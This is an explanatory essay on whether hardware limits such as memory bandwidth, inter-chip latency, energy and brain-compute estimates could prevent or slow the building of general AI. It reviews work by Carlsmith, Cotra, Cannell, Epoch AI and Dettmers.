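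The energy needed to fetch data would also limit the savings from the 200-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues consider possible for CMOS. At their central estimate of the limit, an FP4 operation would use 0.2 femtojoules. Fetching a 4-bit weight at 5 picojoules per bit would then use as much energy as 94,000 operations. Better arithmetic units would save little energy unless engineers also made memory more efficient or kept more of the weights on the chip.

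### Why training reuses weights and text generation often cannot

Training processes text in batches. The chips apply the same weights to every token in a batch, then update the weights once based on all of them. GPT-3 and the open model Falcon-180B used batches of about 4 million tokens, so each weight was reused across far more than the 270 tokens needed to balance the energy.

Reuse also saves time. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations, but the chip only has to read or write 3d² numbers, so it does more arithmetic per number moved when the matrices are larger. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that in FP8 the matrices must be at least about 896 numbers wide to keep an H100's arithmetic units from waiting for memory. For Rubin, the minimum width is about 1,200.

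Text generation allows much less reuse, because a model produces one token at a time and needs each token before it can start on the next. *A3C3* (2026) explains that the chip has to read the weights from high-bandwidth memory again for every token. For a model with 100 billion parameters of 8 bits each, a Rubin needs 4.5 milliseconds to read these 100 gigabytes, so it can produce at most 220 tokens per second for one user. At that rate, the arithmetic uses only a quarter of a percent of the chip's peak speed.

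Serving many users at once restores some of the reuse. A Rubin could use each weight for about 400 conversations in the time it takes to read the next weight. But the chip also has to read the intermediate results stored for each conversation separately. Models that send each token to one of several groups of weights, called experts, need still more users to reuse each weight as often. With 64 equally busy experts, it would take about 26,000 simultaneous tokens for each expert to receive 400.

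Dividing the weights among several chips speeds up each answer only up to a point, because the chips must synchronise. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits of text generation, includes this delay along with memory bandwidth, memory capacity and computing speed. If the 100-billion-parameter model has 100 layers, or successive stages, and the chips exchange data twice per layer at 9 microseconds per exchange, the exchanges add 1.8 milliseconds per token. Eight Rubins would then produce about 420 tokens per second, compared with 220 for one, and adding more chips could not raise the rate above 560.

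*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) argues that the delay between chips matters more for inference than the bandwidth between them. It recommends research on faster connections, computing close to memory, and stacking memory and logic. More memory per chip would also help, since a model that fits on fewer chips needs fewer exchanges between them.

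These limits apply to the speed of one copy of a model, so two copies on separate hardware can still do twice as much work. Even 220 tokens per second is dozens of times faster than people read, so slow text generation would rule out AGI only if a single copy had to think much faster than that. Slow generation can still make AGI more expensive, because a chip that spends most of its time waiting for memory does much less useful work than its peak FLOP/s would allow.

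### Memory bandwidth from 2017 to 2026

Processors have improved much faster than memory. According to *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), the peak speed of server hardware rose 60,000-fold in 20 years, while the bandwidth of DRAM rose 100-fold and that of the connections between chips rose 30-fold.

NVIDIA's AI chips have done better than that. The last column shows how many operations each chip can perform in the time it takes to read one number.

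| Chip | Format | Peak speed (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per number read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | FP16 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 280 |
| A100 (2020) | FP16 | 0.31 | 1.55 | 400 |
| H100 (2022) | FP16 | 0.99 | 3.35 | 590 |
| Rubin (2026) | FP16 | 4 | 22 | 360 |
| H100 (2022) | FP8 | 2 | 3.35 | 590 |
| Rubin (2026) | FP8 | 17.5 | 22 | 800 |

Memory bandwidth grew more slowly than arithmetic speed from the V100 to the H100. From the H100 to Rubin, bandwidth grew 6.6-fold, faster than FP16 speed (4-fold) but slower than FP8 speed (about 9-fold). Shorter number formats also let a chip read more numbers with the same bandwidth. The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth is still large, but since 2022 it has widened by only about a third in FP8 and has narrowed in FP16.

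### Splitting one training run among many chips

Large training runs combine more than one kind of parallelism. GPUs can process different tokens and exchange gradients at the end of each step (data parallelism), or handle different layers and pass results to the GPUs handling the next layers (pipeline parallelism). They can also split each matrix, which requires an exchange after every one or two multiplications (tensor parallelism). In models with experts, different GPUs can hold different experts. Falcon-180B's developers divided the tokens 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the matrices 8 ways, for a total of 4,096 GPUs.

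In a simple pipeline with s stages, each GPU is idle for a fraction (s − 1)/(s − 1 + m) of the time, where m is the number of pieces the batch is cut into. With 8 stages, GPUs are idle 88 percent of the time if the batch is left whole and 10 percent if it is cut into 64 pieces. But smaller pieces allow less reuse of each weight. Better scheduling can remove nearly all the idle time, though it needs more memory.

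As developers add GPUs, each GPU does a smaller share of the arithmetic, but the data it must exchange shrinks more slowly. Eventually the exchanges take longer than the arithmetic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated many ways of dividing a three-month training run among GPUs to find out when this happens. They assumed the usual 20 tokens per parameter, batches that grow with roughly the cube root of the number of parameters, and GPUs that never fail.

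The table gives the largest run that keeps GPUs at 80 percent or more of the utilisation a single GPU can sustain. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a sparse one uses only some of its experts. NVLink is NVIDIA's fast connection between the eight GPUs in an H100 server.

| Hardware | Dense models | Sparse models |
|---|---|---|
| H100 with ordinary networks | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
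| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink between all GPUs and shorter delays | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

Faster chips do not necessarily raise the limit. For dense models, the older A100 reaches 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, slightly more than the H100, because its network and memory are faster relative to its arithmetic.

The largest training runs so far used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a fortieth of the H100 limit for dense models. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, runs will reach that limit about two and a half years after the current largest ones. In its 2024 summary of the work, Epoch AI expected this to take about three years.

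Passing this point makes training less efficient, but not impossible. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that utilisation typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. A run ten times larger in the same time would therefore need 22 to 32 times as many GPUs, rather than ten. That is expensive, but a developer with enough money and electricity could do it.

Chipmakers have also extended their fast networks since 2024. The NVL72 rack links 72 chips, and Google's Ironwood systems link up to 9,216. Both are somewhere between the ordinary H100 servers in the simulation and the hypothetical network with NVLink everywhere, which raises the limit for dense models 20-fold. Larger groups of linked chips do not remove the problem. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) still expects delays, bandwidth and coordination between chips to become the dominant constraints as models spread across more of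 them.

Cheaper computing has made the largest of these runs more realistic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices, and suggested that money might run out before data movement became the main problem. At Rubin's cost of $3.57 an hour, the same computation would cost about $250 billion in FP16 or $57 billion in FP8 if the chips always ran at peak speed, and more at lower speeds.

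### The minimum time per training step

Adding GPUs cannot help once delays take up all the available time. In each training step, data passes forward through all the layers and then back, one layer at a time, because each layer needs the result of the one before. If each layer takes two matrix multiplications in each direction, and each multiplication takes at least a time τ, including communication, a step through L layers takes at least 4Lτ.

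A model with N parameters needs 20N tokens, and so 20N/B steps with a batch of B tokens. To finish within a time T, it must satisfy

(20N/B) × 4Lτ ≤ T, or N ≤ TB/(80Lτ).

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set τ at 9 microseconds, half for starting a multiplication on the GPU and half for the network. With 100 layers, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so at most 2.2 billion steps fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per step, that is enough to train a model with 440 trillion parameters. By the formula 120N², where N is the number of parameters, the training compute is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Buying more GPUs does not raise this maximum, which is called the latency wall.

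This limit is only approximate, because the compute depends on the square of every quantity in the formula for N. Training for a year instead of three months would raise the limit 16-fold, to about 3 × 10³² FLOP. Halving the number of layers would raise it fourfold. Researchers have removed up to half the middle layers of trained models with little loss of performance, but it is unclear whether developers could leave those layers out from the start.

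Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, also from 2024, puts the latency wall between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. One of its calculations assumes nine months of training, batches of 60 million tokens and 120 microseconds per layer, and gives 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The good agreement with Erdil and Schneider-Joseph is partly a coincidence, because differences in the assumptions nearly cancel. Epoch AI allows three times as long for training and batches 15 times as large, but it also assumes slower communication and, by implication, about 850 layers.

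Shorter delays would raise the wall, but delay has improved less since 2017 than any other important measure of hardware performance. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold reduction, to 900 nanoseconds, may be the most that anything like present technology can achieve. Light travels about 180 metres through optical fibre in that time, so GPUs that have to send each other data and receive a reply within one multiplication would have to be less than 90 metres apart.

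A developer would probably run short of electricity well before reaching the latency wall. Performing 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in three months would take 145 million Rubins, even if they ran at their FP8 peak. At 2.5 kilowatts each, they would draw about 360 gigawatts, three quarters of the average output of all American power plants in 2023. More efficient chips would draw less power but would not by themselves shorten the delays.

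### Larger batches

A larger batch lets developers finish training in fewer steps, so it relieves both the bandwidth and the latency limits. Its benefit diminishes because a batch is a sample. It gives an estimate of how to change the weights, and beyond a certain size a more precise estimate hardly helps. In one model that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, the progress per step is

Δ = Δₘₐₓ/(1 + b₀/B),

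where B is the batch size and b₀ measures the noise in the estimate. A batch of size b₀ achieves half the maximum progress. Doubling it achieves two thirds, so twice the computing brings only a third more progress per step.

The noise measure b₀ rises as a model improves, so better models can use larger batches, but researchers disagree about how much larger. Epoch AI reports that a rule Zhang and colleagues published in 2024 would raise the size of training run at which utilisation falls from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. By that rule, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP could use batches of about 100 million tokens. Another rule, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, would raise the threshold to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, a figure Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic.

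The uncertainty about batch size therefore spans five orders of magnitude, far more than any network improvement they consider likely. The limit on a single training run depends at least as much on the training method as on the hardware. Anyone who calls it a permanent limit on AGI would have to show that nobody can find a method with fewer sequential steps.

### Training across several sites

Developers can spread a training run over several data centres to draw on more than one region's electricity supply. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra this way. Each site can process part of a batch and exchange gradients with the others at the end of the step, so data does not have to cross the slow long-distance connection at every layer.

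Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre joining the main American data centres. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to travel around the loop, and synchronising the sites takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day training run would have time for about 240 million steps. With batches of 60 million tokens, the run could reach 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, so even this delay would not be the main obstacle.

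Bandwidth is a tighter limit. A model with 16 trillion parameters has 16 terabytes of gradients at 8 bits each. Sending them round the loop twice through one switch of 51.2 terabits per second takes 5 seconds, which would limit a 300-day training run to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But operators can install more switches and fibre. Epoch AI expected connections of 4,000 to 20,000 terabits per second to be achievable by 2030, enough for runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, and thought their cost would be modest compared with that of the chips.

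These estimates assume that the sites synchronise after every batch. Synchronising once every hundred batches would cut the traffic a hundredfold, but the sites' copies of the model would drift apart between exchanges, which could reduce the quality of the trained model.

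## How much hardware general AI would need

Nobody has built AGI, so nobody can measure how much computing it takes to run. The best evidence comes from the human brain, which is generally intelligent and runs on about 20 watts. Estimates of the computing needed for training start either from how brains develop or from the AI models that companies have already trained.

### Estimating the brain's computing power

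Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. The estimate is not a minimum, because a better program might need fewer FLOP/s.

The first method counts what happens in the brain. It has about 100 billion neurons, cells that signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike passes from one neuron to the next through a synapse, whose strength determines how much the spike affects the receiving cell. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses that each receive 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the brain handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ of these events per second. The simplest model needs one FLOP per event, to add the synapse's strength to the receiving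 neuron's total. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP to cover learning and more complicated chemistry, which gives a range of

10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

A simulation must also work out when each neuron fires. A simple threshold rule, applied 100 times a second, takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The Izhikevich model, which reproduces many firing patterns, takes 13 FLOP per millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell membrane, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond. For 100 billion neurons, the three methods need roughly 10¹³, 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith says he did not choose this range and the synapse range independently, so the match between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

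The second method starts from a task that computers already do and scales up. EfficientNet-B2, a program that recognises objects in pictures about as well as people do on a standard test, needs 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In the middle case, Carlsmith assumes that recognising pictures uses 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain's capacity and that truly human-level recognition would need a hundred times more computing. The whole brain would then need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Other guesses give 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He puts little weight on these figures because it is unclear what fraction of the brain's work such a program does.

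A third method estimates the brain's computation from its internal communication. The research group AI Impacts estimated how many signals per second pass through the brain's synapses, and found that top supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP for each comparable step between points in a network. If brains had the same ratio, they would perform 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check this estimate closely, and there is no obvious reason why brains and supercomputers should have the same ratio.

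Joe Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus on the question.

### The ceiling set by the brain's energy

Carlsmith's fourth method uses the Landauer limit, the least heat released by erasing a bit. At the brain's temperature of 310 kelvin, the limit is

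kT ln 2 = 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

With 20 joules per second, the brain can therefore erase at most

20 / (2.97 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

If each operation erased only one bit and could be replaced by one FLOP, matching the brain would take at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Ordinary arithmetic erases more. Combining two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits, which lowers the ceiling to about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith cites a multiplier design that erases 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which would lower it further, to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

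This ceiling is less certain than the physics behind it, because the brain may not work with anything like FLOPs and some hard problems can be solved without erasing any information. For example, finding the two prime factors of a number can take an enormous number of FLOPs, but it loses no information because the number and its factors determine each other. A brain that computed without erasing could in principle do work that an ordinary computer would need more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s to copy.

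The brain's actual energy use makes this unlikely. The brain's main fuel is ATP, a molecule that releases about 25 kT when a cell uses it, so a 20-watt brain can use at most about 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules per second. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. That would cap the brain's useful computing at about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds this kind of argument more persuasive than the one from erasure, although it depends on a judgement about neurons rather than a law of physics.

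### What these figures mean in current hardware

The table shows what each estimate would require on Rubin GPUs running at their FP16 peak of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The power figures cover only the chips, at 1,800 watts each, and the costs use Ibarra and colleagues' figure of $3.57 per GPU-hour.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Rubin GPUs | Power | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 10¹³ | 1/400 | 4.5 watts | 1 cent |
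| Carlsmith's best guess | 10¹⁵ | 1/4 | 450 watts | $0.89 |
| High end of the range | 10¹⁷ | 25 | 45 kilowatts | $89 |
| Very detailed neuron model | 10²¹ | 250,000 | 450 megawatts | $890,000 |
| Landauer ceiling | 7 × 10²¹ | 1.75 million | 3.2 gigawatts | $6.2 million |

NVIDIA's planned 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubins would reach 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, enough to match 160,000 brains by Carlsmith's best guess, or 1,600 by the high end of his range. Reaching the Landauer ceiling would take 44 such sites. If chips became as efficient as Ho and colleagues think CMOS can be, the power needed at the ceiling would fall from 3.2 gigawatts to 24 megawatts.

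The hypothetical system's 10²⁴ FLOP/s is 140 times the ceiling. AGI would need that much computing power only if the brain computes in a way that digital chips can hardly imitate, or if AGI software is far less efficient than the brain.

### Reasons to think the brain does more

Estimates based on synapse counts could miss much of what neurons do. In an experiment Carlsmith discusses, Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict the behaviour of a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. The network needed about 10 million FLOP for each millisecond. At that rate, 100 billion neurons would need 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is the figure for the detailed model in the table. Carlsmith gives this result little weight because the network had to predict the cell's voltage very precisely, and a smaller one might capture everything that matters for thinking.

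The hardware estimate also depends heavily on how often synapses must be updated. The figure of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second assumes that a simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Updating every synapse each millisecond would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. Some neurons, such as those in an owl's hearing system, respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds.

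Nobody has built a simulation of the worm *C. elegans* that behaves like the worm in a wide range of situations, even though it has only 302 neurons and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. This failure is a good reason to distrust all the estimates. It is weaker evidence that they are too low, because researchers may lack knowledge of how each neuron behaves rather than computing power.

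### Reasons to think the brain wastes computation

Simulating a machine part by part usually takes far more computing than doing its job directly. Carlsmith applies his first method to NVIDIA's V100, a chip with about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock of roughly 10⁹ ticks per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip and assumed one FLOP per transistor per tick would estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times its actual speed of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

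*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) argues that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is more than enough for AGI, even one that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. It gives a 75 percent chance that a single gaming computer of January 2023 could run such a system at human speed. The post uses a video game example to show that a perfect imitation can need far more computing power than one that is good enough. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful imitation of the 3-megahertz Super Nintendo struggled to run it at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, but imitations good enough to play the games had run on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s.

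Brain activity is also redundant. In recordings from local networks of thousands of neurons, about ten variables can describe most of the activity. Some of this redundancy probably protects against noise, which is minimal in digital chips. Brains also did not evolve for most of the work people want from AI. According to the post, a program with fewer than 50 million parameters can play chess better than any human, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses.

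Whole brain regions might be unnecessary too. The cerebellum holds about 80 percent of the brain's neurons, yet a few people lack a cerebellum, and some reportedly have only mild impairments. Carlsmith doesn't subtract it from the estimate, because others who lack one are severely affected and because AGI would have to match the brain at everything, including work that depends on fine motor control.

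The arguments for waste seem somewhat better supported, because engineers can check them on machines they understand. But they show only that some efficient program probably exists, and early AGI may be much less efficient than the best possible version.

### Is the brain already close to the physical limit?

If Carlsmith's best guess is right, the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, or 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/J. Rubin reaches 2.2 × 10¹² FLOP/J in FP16 and 9.7 × 10¹² in FP8, so the brain would be 5 to 23 times as efficient. If the brain were also close to a limit that applies to computers, chips could never become much more efficient than the brain.

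Jacob Cannell argues for this in *Brain Efficiency*, based partly on the energy that wiring needs. He treats a wire as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, and argues that each must use around one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) to pass on a bit reliably. The brain has roughly a million kilometres of wiring, and each nerve fibre carries about 10 bits per second. By this estimate, the brain's wiring needs at least about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts with less reliable signals.

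The rest of his case concerns the synapses, which he treats as tiny analogue multipliers. An analogue device represents a number by how many charged particles flow through it, and random variation in that count makes the result inexact. By his calculation, a multiplication as exact as one with 8-bit numbers takes about 100,000 particles, and all the brain's synapses together need another 0.1 to 1 watts. His total minimum is 0.2 to 2 watts, 5 to 50 times less than the 10 watts he assumes the brain uses.

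*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, objects to each step:

- A computer can recover most of the energy it uses to hold a bit reliably, so reliability need not cost more than the Landauer limit.
- Nothing forces a machine to multiply with analogue signals. Cannell's multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts, while a digital one that erased only its two 8-bit inputs could take as little as 0.32.
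- Moving a bit has no minimum cost. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance for free.

Cannell answered that he meant only conventional computers, which discard the energy of each bit and send signals through ordinary wires. He considers optical links too bulky for short distances and superconducting wires impractical. His critics complained that the phrase "thermodynamic limits" suggests something much stronger, and he agreed to be more careful. The confusion had spread by then, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, about a contest over his claims, describes him as placing the brain at a "fundamental physical frontier".

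The reply is right about the physics. Experiments have erased bits at close to the Landauer limit despite high energy barriers, and designers choose the voltage on a wire. Cannell's figure of one electronvolt per nanometre equals 160 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. By the formula CV², a present-day chip wire uses about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre at 0.7 volts, and the same wire would use about 12 at 0.24 volts. The close match between his figure and existing wires therefore doesn't show that the figure is a minimum.

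Cannell's number for multiplication is, however, a surprisingly good estimate of what ordinary chips can achieve. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit for CMOS, converted to 8-bit numbers, is about 5,200 electronvolts per FLOP, close to his 6,000. The reply's figure of 0.32 electronvolts would require reversible computing, which no one has achieved on a useful scale.

Measurements of living tissue suggest that neurons are far from any thermodynamic limit. According to figures Carlsmith cites, a spike in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses about 2.4 billion ATP molecules, or 6 × 10¹⁰ kT. If all 100 billion neurons fired once a second with that much energy per spike, they would need 26 watts, more than the whole brain uses. Published estimates of the energy needed to transmit one bit range from 10⁵ to 10⁸ kT. Biology can be more efficient than this, since the machinery that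 assembles proteins uses only about ten times the Landauer limit per step.

### What the dispute means for AGI hardware

If Cannell is right, ordinary chips will match the brain's efficiency only near the end of their development. AGI could then not rely on later millionfold gains in hardware efficiency, which is why he expects progress after AGI to be slower than some people fear. If his critics are right, such gains are possible, but mostly in reversible or superconducting machines that engineers don't yet know how to build at scale.

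Neither answer puts AGI out of reach. A machine doesn't have to be as efficient as the brain, because it can draw more power. NVIDIA's site allows 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, as much as 125 brains use. Cannell himself thinks a single 2021 GPU had about enough raw speed to run a brain-sized network at the brain's pace. If the brain is close to the best achievable efficiency, that is good news for AI developers in one respect, because its 20 watts can't be powering a vast amount of computation that estimates have missed.

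The limit would matter more for a system that had to think much faster than people. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second. Cannell calculates that a machine built like the brain, and equally efficient, would use 10 watts at that rate, 10 kilowatts if it ran a thousand times faster and 10 megawatts if it ran a million times faster. Ten megawatts is a tenth of the power of NVIDIA's planned site.

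### How much memory AGI would need

One study that Carlsmith cites found that a synapse can store at least 4.7 bits. At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would store 59 to 590 terabytes, which would fill the high-bandwidth memory of about 200 to 2,000 Rubins. Memory therefore requires far more hardware than speed, for which a quarter of one Rubin might be enough.

Cannell noticed the same mismatch with the chips of 2021. A thousand GPUs could hold one brain-sized network and would be fast enough to run a thousand copies of it. Running only one copy would waste a lot of energy, because moving 10¹⁵ bits over the 3 centimetres between memory and processor takes about 3 kilojoules, and doing it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids this by keeping each synapse's strength where it is and sending only the neurons' signals, which are about 10,000 times fewer numbers. A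 computer can spread this energy over many copies by running them at once.

AGI may need far less memory than one would estimate from the number of synapses in the brain. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that a person has learned at most about 100 billion bits of incompressible information. That is 12.5 gigabytes, or 4 percent of one Rubin's memory. The synapse-based estimate is about 5,000 to 50,000 times higher. One possible reason is that synapses store the same information many times over.

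Current models fall in between. Kimi K3, for example, fills the memory of about six Rubin GPUs. The brain has 36 to 360 times as many synapses as Kimi K3 has parameters, but even 10¹⁵ synapses would fit in a twentieth of the memory of NVIDIA's planned site.

### Cotra's anchors for training

A brain starts with the results of evolution and then learns for decades, whereas an AI developer has to pay for all the training. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his work in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which she defined as AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. This threshold differs from AGI, although the two might need similar hardware.

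Ajeya Cotra's lowest biological anchor for the computation needed to train a model was the computation a person's brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds, that is 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest was the computation done by all animals' nervous systems since neurons evolved, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. A third anchor used the size of the human genome as a guide to how many parameters a model needs.

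The other three anchors extrapolated from artificial neural networks. Training compute was the FLOP/s needed to run the model, multiplied by the number of examples it must learn from and the length of each example in seconds. Length matters because feedback takes longer for some skills than for others. A model that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and needs 10¹⁴ examples would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train if each example lasted a second, but 3 × 10³⁶ if each lasted a year.

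Cotra gave the most weight to the neural network anchors and arrived at a median date of about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022. The spread of 17 orders of magnitude matters more here than either date, because whether a physical limit binds depends on where in that range the requirement falls. A single Rubin could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight years, but CMOS chips at their efficiency limit would take a million years to repeat evolution, even if they used as much energy each year as the world did in 2021.

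The evolution anchor very probably far overestimates the computation needed. Evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, and most of the 10⁴¹ FLOP went into keeping small animals alive. Developers can also start from human text, which contains much of what people have worked out.

### Current training runs and better algorithms

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training runs, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times Cotra's lifetime anchor. At the recent growth rate, a further 200-fold increase, to 10²⁹ FLOP, would take three to four years.

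Training a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses, about 10¹⁴, would take 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. That is 2,400 times the compute of the largest known training runs. Finishing in a year would require 17 gigawatts with Rubin chips at peak efficiency, or 130 megawatts with chips at the CMOS limit.

Brains seem to learn with far less computing than this rule implies. A model with N parameters that generates r tokens per second takes 120N² FLOP to train and about 2Nr FLOP/s to run, so training equals

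120N² / 2Nr = 60N/r seconds

of running. With 10¹⁴ parameters and 10 tokens per second, that is 19 million years, compared with 30 years for a person. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* puts the discrepancy at about seven orders of magnitude and offers no good explanation for it. Evolution may have done some of the training in advance, or people may learn by a better method that developers could eventually find.

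Developers have already found many ways to reduce the compute needed. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper from Epoch AI, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a requirement of 10²⁹ FLOP would fall to roughly 2 × 10²⁶ over the six years since Cotra's report, less than the largest training runs already use. Cotra had assumed a halving only every two to three years, which would have reduced the requirement four- to eightfold over the same period.

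More recently, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) suggested that such gains are less general than they look. It examined an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The individual innovations that the researchers could test or find in the literature explained less than a factor of 100. Most of the improvement they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older networks grows with the amount of compute. Algorithms may therefore have improved much faster for the largest developers than for everyone else, so a steady annual rate is a poor basis for predicting how far the hardware requirement will fall.

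### What the systems of 2026 add

The best AI systems now do a good deal of skilled work. METR, which tests AI models, estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completes half of the tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. In 2020, Carlsmith gave solving a complex software problem within an hour as one example of human-level performance.

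Leading companies don't publish the size of their models, but Kimi K3 gives an idea of how much computation one needs. Even if it used all its 2.8 trillion parameters for every token, generating 100 tokens per second would take 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a little over half of Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. Prices also rule out very high figures for existing systems. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, a single copy would cost $890,000 an hour to run, too much for anyone to sell it as a coding assistant. So software work that once seemed to require a human mind takes far less computation than the highest estimates for the brain.

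These systems still fail at other cognitive work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. More hardware might close this gap, as it has closed others. But if Carlsmith's best guess is right, training the largest models has already taken hundreds of times as much computation as a human brain performs by adulthood, so a better way of learning may matter more than faster chips.

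## The argument that physical limits rule out general AI

By Carlsmith's best guess, a quarter of a Rubin GPU is fast enough to match a human brain, and none of the limits described so far would prevent anyone from using one. Some researchers nevertheless argue that hardware limits will prevent anyone from building AGI, or anything more intelligent than people.

Arguments from physical limits can lead to three different conclusions. Showing that AGI is impossible requires an upper limit on the hardware anyone could ever have, and evidence that AGI needs more. Showing that it is too expensive requires only evidence that the system would cost more than its work is worth, which can change with the price of chips and electricity. The claim that progress will slow down is only that computing power will grow more slowly than before, so it needs no estimate of what AGI requires.

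### Dettmers's case

Tim Dettmers teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and works at the Allen Institute for AI. He is best known for methods of storing AI models in fewer bits, so he knows the hardware well. His December 2025 essay starts from the premise that a computer has to bring distant pieces of data together before it can combine them, and that smaller transistors make combining data much more efficient but help less with moving it. He is largely right, since fetching one weight from memory can take as much energy as hundreds of operations.

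His second principle is that "linear progress needs exponential resources". Each improvement of the same size takes several times the resources of the last one, partly because new ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones. He argues that better GPUs offset the growing demands of larger models for years, but that GPUs have now stopped improving, so developers face the full increase. He expects "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" before further scaling becomes physically infeasible.

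Dettmers does not estimate how much computing AGI would take. His principle implies that each step of progress takes more resources than the last, but without such an estimate it cannot show how many steps remain before AGI. At most, this part of the essay supports the conclusion that progress will slow down.

His stronger conclusion depends heavily on his definition of AGI, which includes physical work. He expects robots to have a limited effect because data about the physical world is too expensive to collect. He also says that factories already have specialised machines and that many of the remaining tasks are not worth automating. His examples are unloading his dishwasher, which takes him two minutes, and sewing sleeves onto T-shirts, an unsolved problem with little economic value. These claims concern data and economics rather than limits on computing, and a machine may well be able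 to do a job that nobody finds worth automating.

If AGI only has to do cognitive work, the argument about robots doesn't apply. Dettmers also thinks highly of what AI can already do in this kind of work. In January 2026 he wrote that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, should write more than 90 percent of all code and text. He added that an AI model had written over 95 percent of his essay on AGI, mostly from his dictation.

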